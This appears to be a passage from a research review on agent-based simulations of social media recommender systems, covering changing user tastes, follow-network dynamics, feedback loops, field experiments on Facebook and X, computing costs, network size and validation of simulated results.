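If her taste is fixed, the thriller is better than the comedy on both clicks and harm. But if α and β are 0.2, watching the thriller once moves her taste from 0.1 to 0.28, which also makes the harmful film more appealing. In the long run, the thriller then gets more clicks but causes more harm, so the comedy is the better choice if avoiding one harmful viewing is worth more than about two clicks.

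The speed of the change matters too. At α = β = 0.2, the thriller becomes the more harmful choice after a single step. If both were 100 times smaller, this would take about 80 steps.

Chee and colleagues prove that the obvious method, which repeatedly lets tastes settle and then chooses the best items for those tastes, can produce a result arbitrarily far from the best policy. Each round treats the current tastes as fixed, so it picks the most clickable items whatever the value of λ. Their own method calculates how a change in recommendations would shift the tastes that users eventually settle into.

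They tested their policy on film ratings from the site MovieLens, with 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres. A film counted as harmful if the film database IMDb rated it "severe" in any category of its parental guide. Compared with a policy that assumed fixed tastes, theirs reduced harmful choices by 15% (adventure and fantasy) to 31% (science fiction) and increased clicks in all five genres. For action films, harmful choices fell from 7.1% to 5.5% and clicks rose from 77.8% to 81.0%. Harmful choices can fall while clicks rise because the policy favours films that are unlike the harmful ones and that users come to like more.

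These gains hold only if the update rule is right. The researchers took the users' starting tastes from the ratings but chose α and β themselves. The study therefore shows that assuming fixed tastes can lead to the wrong policy, but not how fast real tastes change.

### When the follow network can change

In most of the simulations above, nobody follows or unfollows anyone. Koley and Digrajkar, in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, let follow links, posts and the recommender develop together. Each user's tastes, a list of numbers for 30 topics, stay the same. A user who comes across someone else, through a post or a recommendation, follows that person with probability

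σ(−1 + 2 × similarity + engagement)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), similarity compares the two users' tastes, and engagement measures their past interaction from 0 to 1. With no past interaction, a similarity of 0.9 gives a 69% chance of a follow and a similarity of 0.1 gives 31%.

The recommender is a neural network that learns from follow links and reactions and retrains every five steps. When the researchers switched off retraining, its accuracy score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 by step 50 (guessing scores 0.5).

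The main experiments had 100 users and ran for 50 steps, with recommendations starting at step 10, 25 or 40. Koley and Digrajkar measured transitivity, which is how often two people linked to the same person are also linked to each other. It was 0.27 when recommendations began at step 10 and 0.24 when they began at step 40. The late start also made content 9% more diverse, while engagement differed by less than 8%. (The paper's abstract words the effect on transitivity the other way round, but the detailed results all point in this direction.)

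Their explanation is that early recommendations introduce users to others like themselves before they have formed links of their own. When recommendations start later, users have time to form links between groups, and those links persist. A much simpler recommender, which only matched posts to tastes, produced almost the same gap.

But by step 50, one group has had recommendations for 40 steps and the other for only 10, so the comparison changes both when recommendations start and how long they run. Koley and Digrajkar attribute just 15% of the gap to the difference in duration and 58% to the links that formed early. A cleaner test would measure each run the same number of steps after recommendations began. The simulated networks also kept changing until about step 80, so the gap at step 50 might not last. In preliminary tests with more varied posting rates, the gap shrank from 10% to 7%.

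Koley and Digrajkar calibrated the model on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. They took posting rates, topics and numbers of connections from Mastodon's data, and tuned the model to match four measures, including clustering and the share of users who stay. They compared simulated networks with samples of 500 users from Bluesky, and all eight measures were within about 6% of the Bluesky values. For example, reciprocity was 0.354 in the simulation and 0.336 on Bluesky.

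It is hard to tell how independent this check was. The researchers write in one passage that they did not tune the model to Bluesky, but in another that they calibrated it on Bluesky data from the first half of 2024 and tested it on the second half. Errors in that test were 9% to 15%. Clustering on Mastodon is 0.23 in one part of the paper and about 0.7 in another, perhaps because two different measures share a name. The check covers the structure of the network and provides little evidence about what happens when a platform switches recommendations on.

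Other recommenders suggest people to follow instead of posts. Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, simulated several such recommenders on a sample of 500,000 users from Tuenti, a Spanish social network. In each of 20 rounds, a fifth of the users received three suggestions, and the recommenders used the links they accepted in the next round. After a few rounds, some recommenders were mostly suggesting a small group of popular users. How users decided which suggestions to accept mattered less than the algorithm and the starting network.

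The model probably exaggerates the recommender's role, because users never unfollow anyone or find new people on their own. Over the whole run, an average user gets 12 suggestions but starts with only 5.6 links. If users accepted half of the suggestions, the recommender would create more links than they started with.

A smaller version of this has happened on X. Gauthier and colleagues took people who had been using the newest-first feed and moved some of them to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Afterwards, 11.7% of those who were moved followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. This also changed what they would have seen if they had switched back. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their newest-first feeds was 9 percentage points higher, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 15.5.

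On X, a user's newest-first feed partly depends on which accounts the algorithm introduced them to earlier, so switching the algorithm off doesn't fully undo its effect. A simulation with fixed follow links can't produce this lasting effect, because a simulated user would get the same newest-first feed whether or not they had spent the previous weeks on the algorithmic feed.

### When the recommender learns from its own choices

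Retraining can cause problems even if tastes and follow links never change. Suppose a user likes 30% of the jazz posts she sees and 30% of the folk posts. Her first feed happens to contain six jazz posts and four folk posts, so on average she likes 1.8 jazz posts and 1.2 folk posts. A recommender that only counts likes will rate jazz higher. If it fills her next feed in proportion to her likes, she gets six jazz posts again, and her reactions seem to confirm that she prefers jazz. If it gives extra space to whichever topic is ahead, jazz gradually takes over the feed.

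*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) studied this loop with 100 simulated users whose tastes stayed fixed. At each step, every user chose the item with the highest score among those she had not consumed before. The score was how much she expected to like the item multiplied by n^(−0.8), where n was its place in the list. She would choose the tenth item over the first only if she expected to like it more than six times as much.

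The researchers compared recommenders under two schedules. In the first, users saw new items in random order for 50 steps, then the recommender trained once and ran for another 50. In the second, the random period lasted 10 steps, and the recommender then retrained at every step for the remaining 90. They paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender, and measured how much the two users' choices overlapped. For comparison, they measured the same pairs under an ideal recommender that ranked items by users' actual tastes.

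When recommenders were trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity seen with the ideal recommender. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made choices more alike than the ideal recommender did, without a corresponding gain in how much users liked what they chose. Users who benefited less from the system tended to be those whose choices had converged most.

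Lucherini and colleagues rebuilt this simulation to test T-RECS. Neither version isolates the effect of retraining, because in both, the recommender that trained repeatedly also began with much less random data and ran for longer. It could also recommend new items as they appeared, while the one that trained once was limited to items from the first 50 steps.

One remedy is to account for what the recommender showed. In the jazz example, dividing likes by posts shown gives 1.8 / 6 and 1.2 / 4, both 30%. Chaney and colleagues tried weighting the data to correct for this kind of bias. In a preliminary test with repeated training, the weighting made users less alike and made them like their choices more.

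Ratings can become distorted in a similar way. Adomavicius and colleagues describe simulations in which the system shows users the ratings it predicts they will give, which pulls their actual ratings towards the predictions. The system is then retrained on those ratings, so the errors build up. In other simulations they describe, recommendations became less accurate over time when users relied on them too heavily, while mixing in some generally popular items helped keep the recommendations relevant.

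Bartley and colleagues retrained the recommender in their simulation but kept users' preferences fixed. Li and Gao never retrained their rebuilt ranker.

### What field experiments have found

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram to test whether changing a feed changes people's politics. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting users from the usual algorithmic feeds to newest-first ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

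The drop in time spent matters for simulations such as the one by Bartley and colleagues, in which users log on equally often whichever feed they have. A simulation can produce this drop with fixed tastes if a behaviour rule makes users leave sooner when they see less that they like.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a related experiment with 23,377 Facebook users from late September to late December 2020. For half of them, the feed demoted all content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. That content fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what they saw, while content from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. None of the eight main attitude measures changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

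When Gauthier and colleagues moved people from the newest-first feed to the algorithmic one in the experiment on X, their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). These people were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to have the same priorities as Republicans, such as immigration and crime. Moving people in the other direction had no detectable effect on their views, and neither move affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

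Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the new follow links explain much of this asymmetry. Once people follow accounts they like, those accounts stay in their feed after the algorithm is switched off. If so, the 2020 experiments may have found no effect because they switched the algorithm off after it had influenced people. But the people who started on each feed may also have differed. Only about a quarter of the participants on X had been using the newest-first feed, which they had to select themselves, and they may have reacted differently for reasons the researchers could not measure.

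Researchers have also changed feeds in ways that no platform offers. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a 10-day experiment with 1,256 people on X before the 2024 election. A browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved them up or down the feed for a week. Moving them down reduced participants' hostility towards the other party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

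The six-month Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a smaller effect than the 10-day experiment. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the organisers' summary, reports that polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations. The effect in the 10-day experiment would be about 0.1 standard deviations if people's ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 points.

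The longer experiments have not found larger effects. This doesn't show that effects fade, because the experiments changed different things and measured different outcomes. Some attitudes may also take longer to change than others. The X study's researchers suggest in the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* that opinions on current issues may shift quickly, while party identity could take much longer than a few weeks. Nyhan and colleagues could not measure the cumulative effect of years on Facebook, and call for longer experiments and studies of new users.

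### Attitudes are not the same as tastes

These experiments mostly measured political opinions and feelings, whereas the fixed-preference assumption is about how users react to posts. Someone could come to enjoy angrier videos without changing her views on immigration, or change her views and keep liking the same posts. A null result on attitudes therefore supports the assumption only indirectly.

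Nyhan and colleagues found that people whose feeds contained less like-minded content were more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. Their rate of comments and reshares on these posts rose by 0.13 standard deviations, and their rate of clicks and likes by 0.04. They also became slightly less likely to engage with each post from the other side, although they saw more such posts.

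The reaction rate changed with the feed policy, but this doesn't necessarily violate the assumption of fixed preferences, because the mix of posts changed too and could explain the result. The average person saw 143 like-minded posts a day in the control group and 92 in the treated group. Suppose 43 of the 143 came from close friends, whose posts a user likes 20% of the time, and 100 came from pages, whose posts she likes 5% of the time. She would like 13.6 posts, or 9.5% of them. If the demotion mostly removed posts from pages, she might be left with 40 from friends and 52 from pages. With the same tastes, she would then like 10.6 posts, or 11.5%.

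People may also have valued like-minded posts more once those posts became scarcer, and the overall rates aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. In either case, a simulation that gives all like-minded posts the same chance of a like would predict a 36% fall in likes in this example, when the actual fall is 22%. People's tastes for individual posts can stay fixed and still appear to change when a researcher groups the posts into broad categories.

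Behaviour after an experiment ends is also hard to interpret. In the YouTube experiment by Yu and colleagues, people went on watching somewhat more news in the week after the researchers stopped altering their viewing history. They might have acquired a taste for news, or YouTube's recommender might have kept suggesting more of it because of what they had watched.

A direct test would randomly assign people to different feeds for several months, then show everyone the same posts in the same order. A difference in reactions between the groups would then point to a change in the users themselves. Repeating the test at several points would show how quickly users change, which is needed to set α in a model like that of Chee and colleagues.

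### How long tastes can stay fixed

Fixed preferences are a fair approximation for questions about exposure over a session or a few days. A new feed immediately and substantially changes what people see. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, exposure to like-minded content fell by 0.77 standard deviations, while any change in attitudes over three months was below 0.12 standard deviations. If tastes for content change as slowly as these attitudes did, those changes will have little effect on what people see in the first few days. The reaction probabilities still need to distinguish between posts finely enough to avoid the problem with broad categories.

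A study of who gets attention over several weeks can probably still hold tastes fixed, but it should let the recommender retrain and let users follow new accounts. Follow links matter most for a newest-first feed, because they determine everything it shows. A simulation of a platform switching its algorithm off should therefore start with a network that developed while the algorithm was on.

Simulations of radicalisation, or of harm over months and years, need users whose tastes can change, because that change is part of what the researcher is studying. Assuming fixed preferences is also riskier when simulating new users, who may have weaker habits and follow few accounts.

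A researcher without good estimates of α can rerun the simulation with several small values and record when the ranking of the feeds changes. In the film example, with α and β at 0.002, the thriller becomes the more harmful choice after about 80 steps. For someone who watches a film a day, a comparison with fixed tastes would pick the thriller, which is less harmful for the first two months but more harmful by the end of the third.

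## How large the simulated network must be and what it costs

Trying several values of α, or simulating many months, is practical only if each run takes little compute. The amount of compute depends on the number of users, how the feed chooses posts, and how users decide what to do.

### Where the computing time goes

At each step, the program decides who logs on, gathers candidate posts for those users, scores the candidates and, if the recommender learns, retrains it. Deciding who logs on takes one random number per user, which costs almost nothing. The number of scores in a run is

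active users per step × candidates scored per user × steps

and retraining comes on top of that.

In the Twitter simulation by Bartley and colleagues, each of 173,000 users logs on with probability 0.083 at each step, so about 14,400 are active at a time. If the program scored 500 candidates for each active user, a 36-step run would require 14,400 × 500 × 36 ≈ 259 million scores. At a millionth of a second per score, that would take about four minutes. A recommender 100 times slower would take about seven hours.

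The actual number is probably much lower, because the study measures only the feeds of its 5,599 core users. About 465 of these users are active per step, so building feeds only for active core users takes 8.4 million scores.

Retraining could then take the most compute. Both trained recommenders made ten passes through their training data at every step. With 30-post feeds, core users see about 14,000 posts per step. If the recommender trains on everything they have seen so far, it has 14,000 examples at the first step and 500,000 at the last, and the ten passes per step total about 93 million examples over the run. With 100-post feeds, the total is about 310 million. Doubling the number of steps would nearly quadruple the total, because later steps train on more data.

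Bartley and colleagues found that complex recommenders and long feeds took longer to run than expected. They did not test other recommenders or longer feeds, and they call the short duration of their runs a clear limitation.

Without retraining, delivering feeds and simulating users' reactions to them takes most of the running time. In *Hardware Acceleration of Agent-Based Simulations of Social Media*, Gausen, Guo and Luk timed a simpler model of X with 50,000 users. Simulating users as they log on, receive a feed and react took 87% of the running time, and setting up the network took most of the rest.

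### Splitting the network across processors

Bartley and colleagues used Repast HPC, a C++ system for running agent-based models on many processors at once. According to the Repast project, it works on anything from a workstation to a supercomputer. It divides the users among processes, which are copies of the program that run in parallel, each with its own memory.

A user in one process may follow someone in another, so the follower's process needs an up-to-date copy of that account. Simulations set on a map have a similar problem at borders, which they solve by letting two processes share a strip of land along the border (*Agent-based Modeling of Social Phenomena for HPC* (2021)). A follow network has no such borders. If the program assigned users to eight processes at random, seven in eight follow links, or about 1.3 million of the 1.5 million, would cross between processes. Putting users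 who interact often in the same process reduces the traffic, but a hub would still have followers in every process.

If processes waited for every copy to be up to date, the simulation would lose much of the speed gained by running them in parallel. *High Performance Agent-Based Modeling in Repast HPC*, from the US supercomputing centre ALCF, explains that this speed comes from letting processes move ahead independently, so they inevitably fall out of step. In a feed simulation, a user might then see an old like count or miss a new post.

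When feeds are limited to friends and friends-of-friends, each process needs posts only from accounts within two links of its own users. Bartley and colleagues say this allowed them to partition the network. But a process with a few hundred core users might still need posts from much of the network. If thinning the network kept all the links among core users, the average core user follows about 124 others, who follow 268 accounts each. That makes about 33,000 two-link paths from each core user, although many lead to the same accounts.

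A feed that draws on the whole platform removes the limit. The simulated users publish about 24,000 posts per step, and every process would need all of them. Copying the posts is manageable, but scoring a full day's posts, about 570,000, for each of 14,400 active users is not. That takes 8.2 billion scores per step, compared with 7.2 million when each user has 500 candidates.

A popularity feed needs only one ranked list for all users, but the program must first collect the reactions from every process. A personalised feed needs a quick first selection, like Twitter's, which picked about 1,500 candidates. Retraining a shared recommender also requires data from every process, even if the feeds are local.

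### Faster hardware and simpler users

Graphics processors can run thousands of simple calculations at once, so they suit simulations in which all users follow the same rule. Gausen and colleagues ran 50,000 users for 100 steps in 88.8 seconds on one processor core, 16.5 seconds with eight parallel threads, and 0.49 seconds on a high-end gaming graphics card. Switching from Mesa, a general modelling framework, to their own C++ program gave a larger speedup. For 1,000 users with 100 connections each, the earlier Mesa version took 19 seconds, while the C++ program took 0.07 seconds on one core, about 260 times faster.

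To save memory, they capped each user at 1,000 connections, reasoning that only 0.06% of X users have more followers than that. The capped network has the right average number of followers but no hubs, and on X those few large accounts may have most of the links. Gausen and colleagues put the average at 700 followers; if everyone else averaged 50, the top 0.06% would need more than a million each to reach it.

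The Python toolkit T-RECS makes a simulation easy to write. The opening example from Lucherini and colleagues has 1,000 users and 10,000 items and takes three lines of code. Their project poster describes modelling millions of agents, but its study of how posts spread used networks of 200, 500 and 1,000 users.

Murić, Tregubov and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale agent-based simulations of online social networks*, gave about 200,000 simulated users more individual behaviour. The team entered a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to predict six weeks of activity on Twitter, Reddit and GitHub, a site for sharing software. When a Twitter user became active, a trained model estimated the user's chance of retweeting each visible tweet, and the user retweeted one of the most likely. Tweets stayed visible for at most two days, which limited how many the model had to assess.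 The simulation ran on six servers, each with eight processors and 16 GB of memory, and the team's models performed best in the competition.

The contest tested predictions of what people would do on the platforms as they were, so it doesn't show that the models could predict the effect of a new feed. An earlier entry by the same group, *Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem* (2019), succeeded partly because GitHub users change their behaviour slowly, which favours rules that need little computation and are based on each user's past.

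### What language-model users cost

*OASIS* (2024), the framework that Li, Wertz and colleagues used for their news study, can simulate up to a million language-model users. Most studies are far smaller. *POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) simulated three controversies on the Chinese platform Weibo with 1,530 to 1,987 users. Each simulation made 11,670 to 39,945 calls to a language model, processed 13 to 47 million tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word), and took 1.9 to 8.3 hours.

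At that rate, one run of the Twitter simulation would take three to four and a half days with one call per session, because its 173,000 users log on about 517,000 times in 36 steps. The 45 combinations of feed, feed length and trait prevalence would take at least four months if run one after another. But the 5,599 core users account for only about 17,000 of those sessions. A researcher could use the language model only for them, and use simple rules or archived posts for everyone else. One run would then take about two to four hours.

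Dollar estimates vary widely. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* estimates that 18 set-ups with 100 language-model users would cost about $50,000, based on a 2023 simulation in which 25 characters cost about $1,000. The largest Weibo run would cost $47 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

Another way to save money is to query the language model about a type of person instead of each individual. *OASIS* lists a system called AgentTorch that does this for groups defined by traits such as age and gender. This saves the most when everyone in a group faces the same situation. In a personalised feed, members of the same group see different posts, so one answer can't easily apply to all of them.

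| Simulation | Users | How users decide | Hardware or service | Reported running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gausen and colleagues | 50,000 | Fixed probabilities | One graphics card | 0.49 seconds |
| Murić and colleagues | About 200,000 | Trained prediction models | Six servers | Not given |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,530–1,987 | Language model | Online model service | 1.9–8.3 hours |

### What a smaller network changes

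The usual way to save computing time is to simulate fewer people. Bartley and colleagues report keeping about 4% of the users in their source data but don't say how they chose them.

If a researcher keeps a random 4% of users, the sample will most likely include none of the ten most-followed accounts. Heavily followed accounts cause much of the friendship paradox, so the gap between a typical account and a typical followed account would shrink. A sample that includes one of the ten could behave quite differently from one that doesn't.

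Random sampling also lengthens the paths between people, because it removes the people who connect them. In a random network of n users with k connections each, the average path has roughly ln n / ln k links. For 173,000 users with 20 connections each, that is about 4 links. A random tenth of them would have only 2 connections each, and the average path would grow to about 14 links. A new network of 17,300 users with 20 connections each would have an average path of about 3.3 links. Posts would therefore spread too slowly in the sample and slightly too fast in the new network.

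The supply of posts may matter most for comparing feeds. At the posting rates in the Twitter simulation, 1,000 accounts publish 137 posts an hour, so a 30-post feed for a user who follows them all has to leave out most of the posts. If the sample keeps a fifth of the accounts, only 27 posts remain, and every feed policy that draws on them shows the user all 27. This would make the choice of algorithm seem irrelevant, as probably happened on the Reddit-like structure in the study by Saeed and colleagues. Shortening the feed in the same proportion would keep the share of posts left out about the same.

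In *Optimization of Large-scale Agent-based Simulations through Automated Abstraction and Simplification*, Tregubov and Blythe tested simulating only a sample of users. Their full Twitter simulation had 650,000 users and took 172 minutes. Keeping only the 300,000 most active users cut the time to 43 minutes and still predicted real activity well, while random samples did poorly. But one of their two measures was how well the simulation identified the 5,000 most active users, and a random half of the population leaves out about half of those users. On GitHub, random samples worked very well for predicting which users would be popular.

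Keeping the most active people also changes whom the simulation represents. Zhang and colleagues started with between 416,000 and 725,000 Weibo users per controversy and kept fewer than 2,000, partly by dropping those who posted little. Their results may describe the people who argue, but readers can infer little from them about what the much larger audience saw.

How much this matters depends on the outcome:

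- **Rare traits.** If one person in 1,000 has a trait, a network of 1,000 has about one such person. Repeated runs provide more examples, but seldom a group of trait-holders who follow one another.
- **Cascades.** A post can't reach more people than the network contains. On the T-RECS poster, posts that reached 100 users were extremely rare, but 100 is half of the smallest network and a tenth of the largest.
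- **Inequality.** In the scale-free networks that Morini and colleagues used, the largest hub has roughly 300 connections among 1,000 users, or about a third of everyone. With 100,000 users it would have about 3,000, or 3%. Small networks therefore exaggerate the share of people one hub can reach.

The number of posts can also change a measure of inequality even if the ranking stays the same. On the TikTok-like structure, about nine posts, or 0.2% of the total, filled everyone's popularity feed. With ten times as many posts, the same nine would be 0.02%. Such percentages can therefore be compared only between feeds in simulations of the same size.

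### One comparison at several sizes

In the clearest test of size, Koley and Digrajkar's *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* repeated its comparison of early and late recommendations in larger networks. The gap in transitivity (how tightly knit the network is) was 10% with 100 users, 8% with 1,000, 6% with 5,000 and 5% with 10,000. The 10,000-user result was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and it came from three random seeds instead of ten because the runs required so much computation.

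The effect kept its direction but halved in size. Koley and Digrajkar suggest that it levels off at around 5% on large platforms, but their results show no sign of this. The gap fell by 2 points between 100 and 1,000 users and by 3 points between 1,000 and 10,000. If it kept falling by 3 points for every tenfold increase, it would disappear at around half a million users. The Mastodon servers they have in mind typically have 1,000 to 10,000 users, so the relevant effect is 5% to 8%.

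In the larger networks, the recommender also used a sample of 32 neighbours per user to make retraining feasible, so size was not the only thing that changed. With 5,000 users, each retraining still took 12 seconds on a graphics processor.

Their formulas for extrapolating further need checking. They say that clustering follows 0.82 × n^(−0.08), where n is the number of users, and reaches 0.68 at 10,000 users, but the formula gives 0.39. The exponent may be a misprint, since −0.02 would give 0.68. Their formula for path length gives about 8.3 links for 500 users, but their comparison with Bluesky reports 3.8 for simulated networks of that size.

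Other simulations show stronger effects as they grow. *OASIS* reports that larger groups of language-model users showed stronger group dynamics and more diverse opinions. A small network can therefore overstate or understate an effect. An unchanged result also doesn't always mean that size is unimportant. Li and Gao's results were identical for every number of users because their simulated users took no part in the calculation.

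### More users, more runs or better behaviour

Giabbanelli and Beerman, in *Accelerating Hybrid Agent-Based Models and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, list the usual ways to save computing time: simulating smaller populations, which makes subgroups harder to study; testing fewer scenarios; and doing fewer runs, which leaves more uncertainty. Making users behave more realistically also takes computing time, which leaves less for population size, scenarios and runs. Murić and colleagues trained models for their simulated users, but the simulation was too large to tune those models through repeated runs.

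Hardware affects how many runs must be given up to simulate more users. For Gausen and colleagues, one run with 50,000 users took as long as five runs with 10,000 users on a single processor core, but only about as long as two on the graphics card.

Simulating more users helps when the outcome depends on hubs, long cascades or small groups, but does little when chance events early in a run decide its result. On the TikTok-like structure, a million users with ten-post popularity feeds would still see about ten posts that became popular early. Average quality would therefore vary between seeds about as much as it did with 10,000 users, and only more runs would give a reliable average. Adding users or runs will not correct errors in the like probabilities.

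A sensible approach is to start with a small network, run enough seeds to measure the difference between two feeds precisely, and then repeat the comparison at two or three larger sizes with the same number of candidate posts per feed slot. If the difference stays about the same, the remaining resources are better used for more seeds or for data about how people react to posts. If it keeps shrinking, as it did for Koley and Digrajkar, the researcher needs to simulate a network close to the size of the platform being studied.

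## What counts as evidence that a simulated result holds on a real platform

More users and more runs make a simulation's answer more precise, but they don't show that it transfers, meaning that it also holds on a real platform. For that, researchers have to compare the model with something outside it. The main kinds of check, from weakest to strongest, are:

1. Plausible output. The results look like real life. For example, a few posts get most of the attention, or users split into political camps.
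2. A match with facts used in calibration, such as the average number of replies in Li and Gao's model of X.
3. A match with held-out facts, such as the impression counts that Li and Gao had set aside.
4. The right order. The model predicts which of two feed policies will produce more of some outcome, and a live test agrees.
5. The right size. The model also predicts how big the difference will be, as the YouTube Music simulation did for the number of artists shown.

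Zhao and colleagues used two kinds of held-out check in their shopping study. In a replay, the simulator predicts a real shopper's next action from each recorded situation. In a rollout, the simulator makes every choice itself. A rollout is harder to pass because an early mistake can lead to pages the real shopper never saw, but both checks use feeds that the platform had already produced.

Ranking two policies in the right order is weak evidence, since a random guess would be right half the time. Correct rankings across many tests are stronger evidence. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with 55 past tests on a food platform, using only information from before each test. But a simulator can rank policies correctly and still get the size of the difference wrong, as most of the simulators that Zhao and colleagues tested did.

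### Two behaviour rules that fit the same data

Suppose a platform's current feed always shows five posts from friends, followed by five from pages the user follows. In the logs, users like 30% of the friends' posts and 10% of the pages' posts.

One researcher concludes that people prefer their friends' posts, and her rule gives a friend's post a 30% chance of a like and a page's post a 10% chance, wherever they appear. Another concludes that people mostly look at the top of the feed, and his rule gives any post in the top five places a 30% chance and any post below them 10%.

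The platform is considering a newest-first feed, which would typically contain six posts from friends and four from pages, with two of the friends' posts in the top five.

| | Likes on friends' posts | Likes on pages' posts | Total likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current feed, either rule | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Newest-first, if people prefer friends | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Newest-first, if people prefer the top | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

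Friends' posts get 20% more likes under the first rule and lose a third of their likes under the second. Both rules fit the logs perfectly, and both would fit any amount of held-out data from the current feed, because that feed always puts friends' posts at the top. The platform could distinguish between the rules by shuffling the feed for a few users, since 1,000 friends' posts shown in the bottom half would get about 300 likes under one rule and 100 under the other.

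Modellers call it equifinality when different settings produce similar summary figures from different underlying patterns, as *Complementary Characterization of Agent-Based Models via Computational Mechanics and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. It can affect even very simple models. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025) examines a model in which people are influenced only by others whose opinions are close enough to their own. Estimating a single hidden quantity caused problems even when every other quantity was observed in full detail.

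A snapshot of a polarized platform is consistent with two opposing accounts of how people respond to what they see. If people move towards the opinions they see, a more mixed feed should bring them together, but if they recoil from opposing opinions, it should drive them apart. IAST's *Should we burst our filter bubbles?*, an interview with a researcher who models opinions, contrasts the views of two technology executives. Jack Dorsey said in 2018 that Twitter needed to stop contributing to filter bubbles, while Mark Zuckerberg claimed that showing people an article from the opposite perspective can deepen polarization.

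### Judging simulations as experiments

How much checking a simulation needs depends on its purpose. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two older models. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay, with pumps calibrated to measurements from the bay, to see whether a dam would improve the city's water supply. Tests on the model suggested that the dam wouldn't improve the supply and would do serious ecological damage. The model had to resemble the bay because it was used to predict what would happen there. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation doesn't resemble any real city, but it still shows that a single preference about neighbours is enough to divide a neighbourhood.

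Winecoff and colleagues argue that most simulations of recommenders are closer to Schelling's model, and that readers should judge them as they would a laboratory experiment. This means asking whether the researchers defined their measures well, isolated one cause, and described their methods fully enough for others to repeat them, standards that much of the field does not meet.

Their main example is four simulations of filter bubbles. Two of them, including the one by Chaney and colleagues, attribute narrowing to the algorithm's feedback loop. The other two attribute it mainly to users' own preferences and behaviour, and one of these finds that recommendations can prevent it. The studies measure different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Chaney and colleagues measured whether different users choose the same items, while the study with the favourable result mainly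 measured whether each user's successive choices are similar. That study also compared users with one another and, like Chaney and colleagues, found that recommendations made them more alike. Both results can be true at once, as they were in Fleder and Hosanagar's market. The four studies also differ in their items, behaviour rules and recommenders, so nobody can tell which difference explains the remaining disagreement.

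Winecoff and colleagues also describe rebuilding two published simulations, which took months even though both papers were detailed. They rebuilt one of these, by Chaney and colleagues, to test T-RECS. Chaney and colleagues had paired users by the recommender's current estimate of their tastes, but Winecoff's team first paired them by their actual tastes. This difference of one line of code out of hundreds led to the opposite conclusion. With the original pairs, the recommenders made users more alike than an ideal recommender would, but with pairs based on actual tastes, two of the main recommenders made them less alike.

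This is likely because each method picks the pairs of people that one of the two recommenders treats most similarly. An ideal recommender shows the same items to people with the same actual tastes, while a trained one does so for people it estimates to be similar. Neither measure is wrong, but either one alone is incomplete.

Winecoff and colleagues recommend that simulation studies share a few core measures, use standard implementations and publish their code. These steps would make studies easier to compare and repeat, but they wouldn't show that a result holds on a real platform, because teams using the same mistaken rule for user behaviour would agree with one another and still be wrong. Winecoff and colleagues also argue from a few examples, so their paper doesn't show how common each fault is.

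### Validation when language models play the users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, systematically reviewed 35 simulation studies in which language-model users interact. They looked in each study for a check that matches the study's purpose, evidence from real people, and results from repeated runs.

Fifteen of the 35 studies relied entirely on subjective checks, and 22 used them as their main method. These checks included asking people or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable, and noting that the results resembled a known social pattern. About half the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence. Most studies reported a single run. One person classified all the studies, so some borderline cases could have been classified differently, but probably not enough to change the overall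 results.

Plausible output is especially weak evidence when a language model simulates the users. The model was probably trained on research about echo chambers, so when its simulated users form one, it may be reproducing that research. Objective checks can also measure the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg note that a realistic writing style is weak evidence about the effect of a feed algorithm. A study of feeds should check what users share, whom they follow and how they respond to what they see.

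Repeated runs are expensive, which may be why they are rare. Larooij and Törnberg priced a simulation with 100 users and 100,000 calls to a language model at $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 with a larger one. Testing ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs and would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (The review gives half a million dollars for the larger model, but this doesn't fit its own price per run.)

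Running a simulation many times with one prompt can give a precise result without revealing that it depends on how the researcher wrote the prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a repeated game in which each player chooses to cooperate or betray. They described the same character in a paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Changing only the layout shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but shifted another model's by only 1 point.

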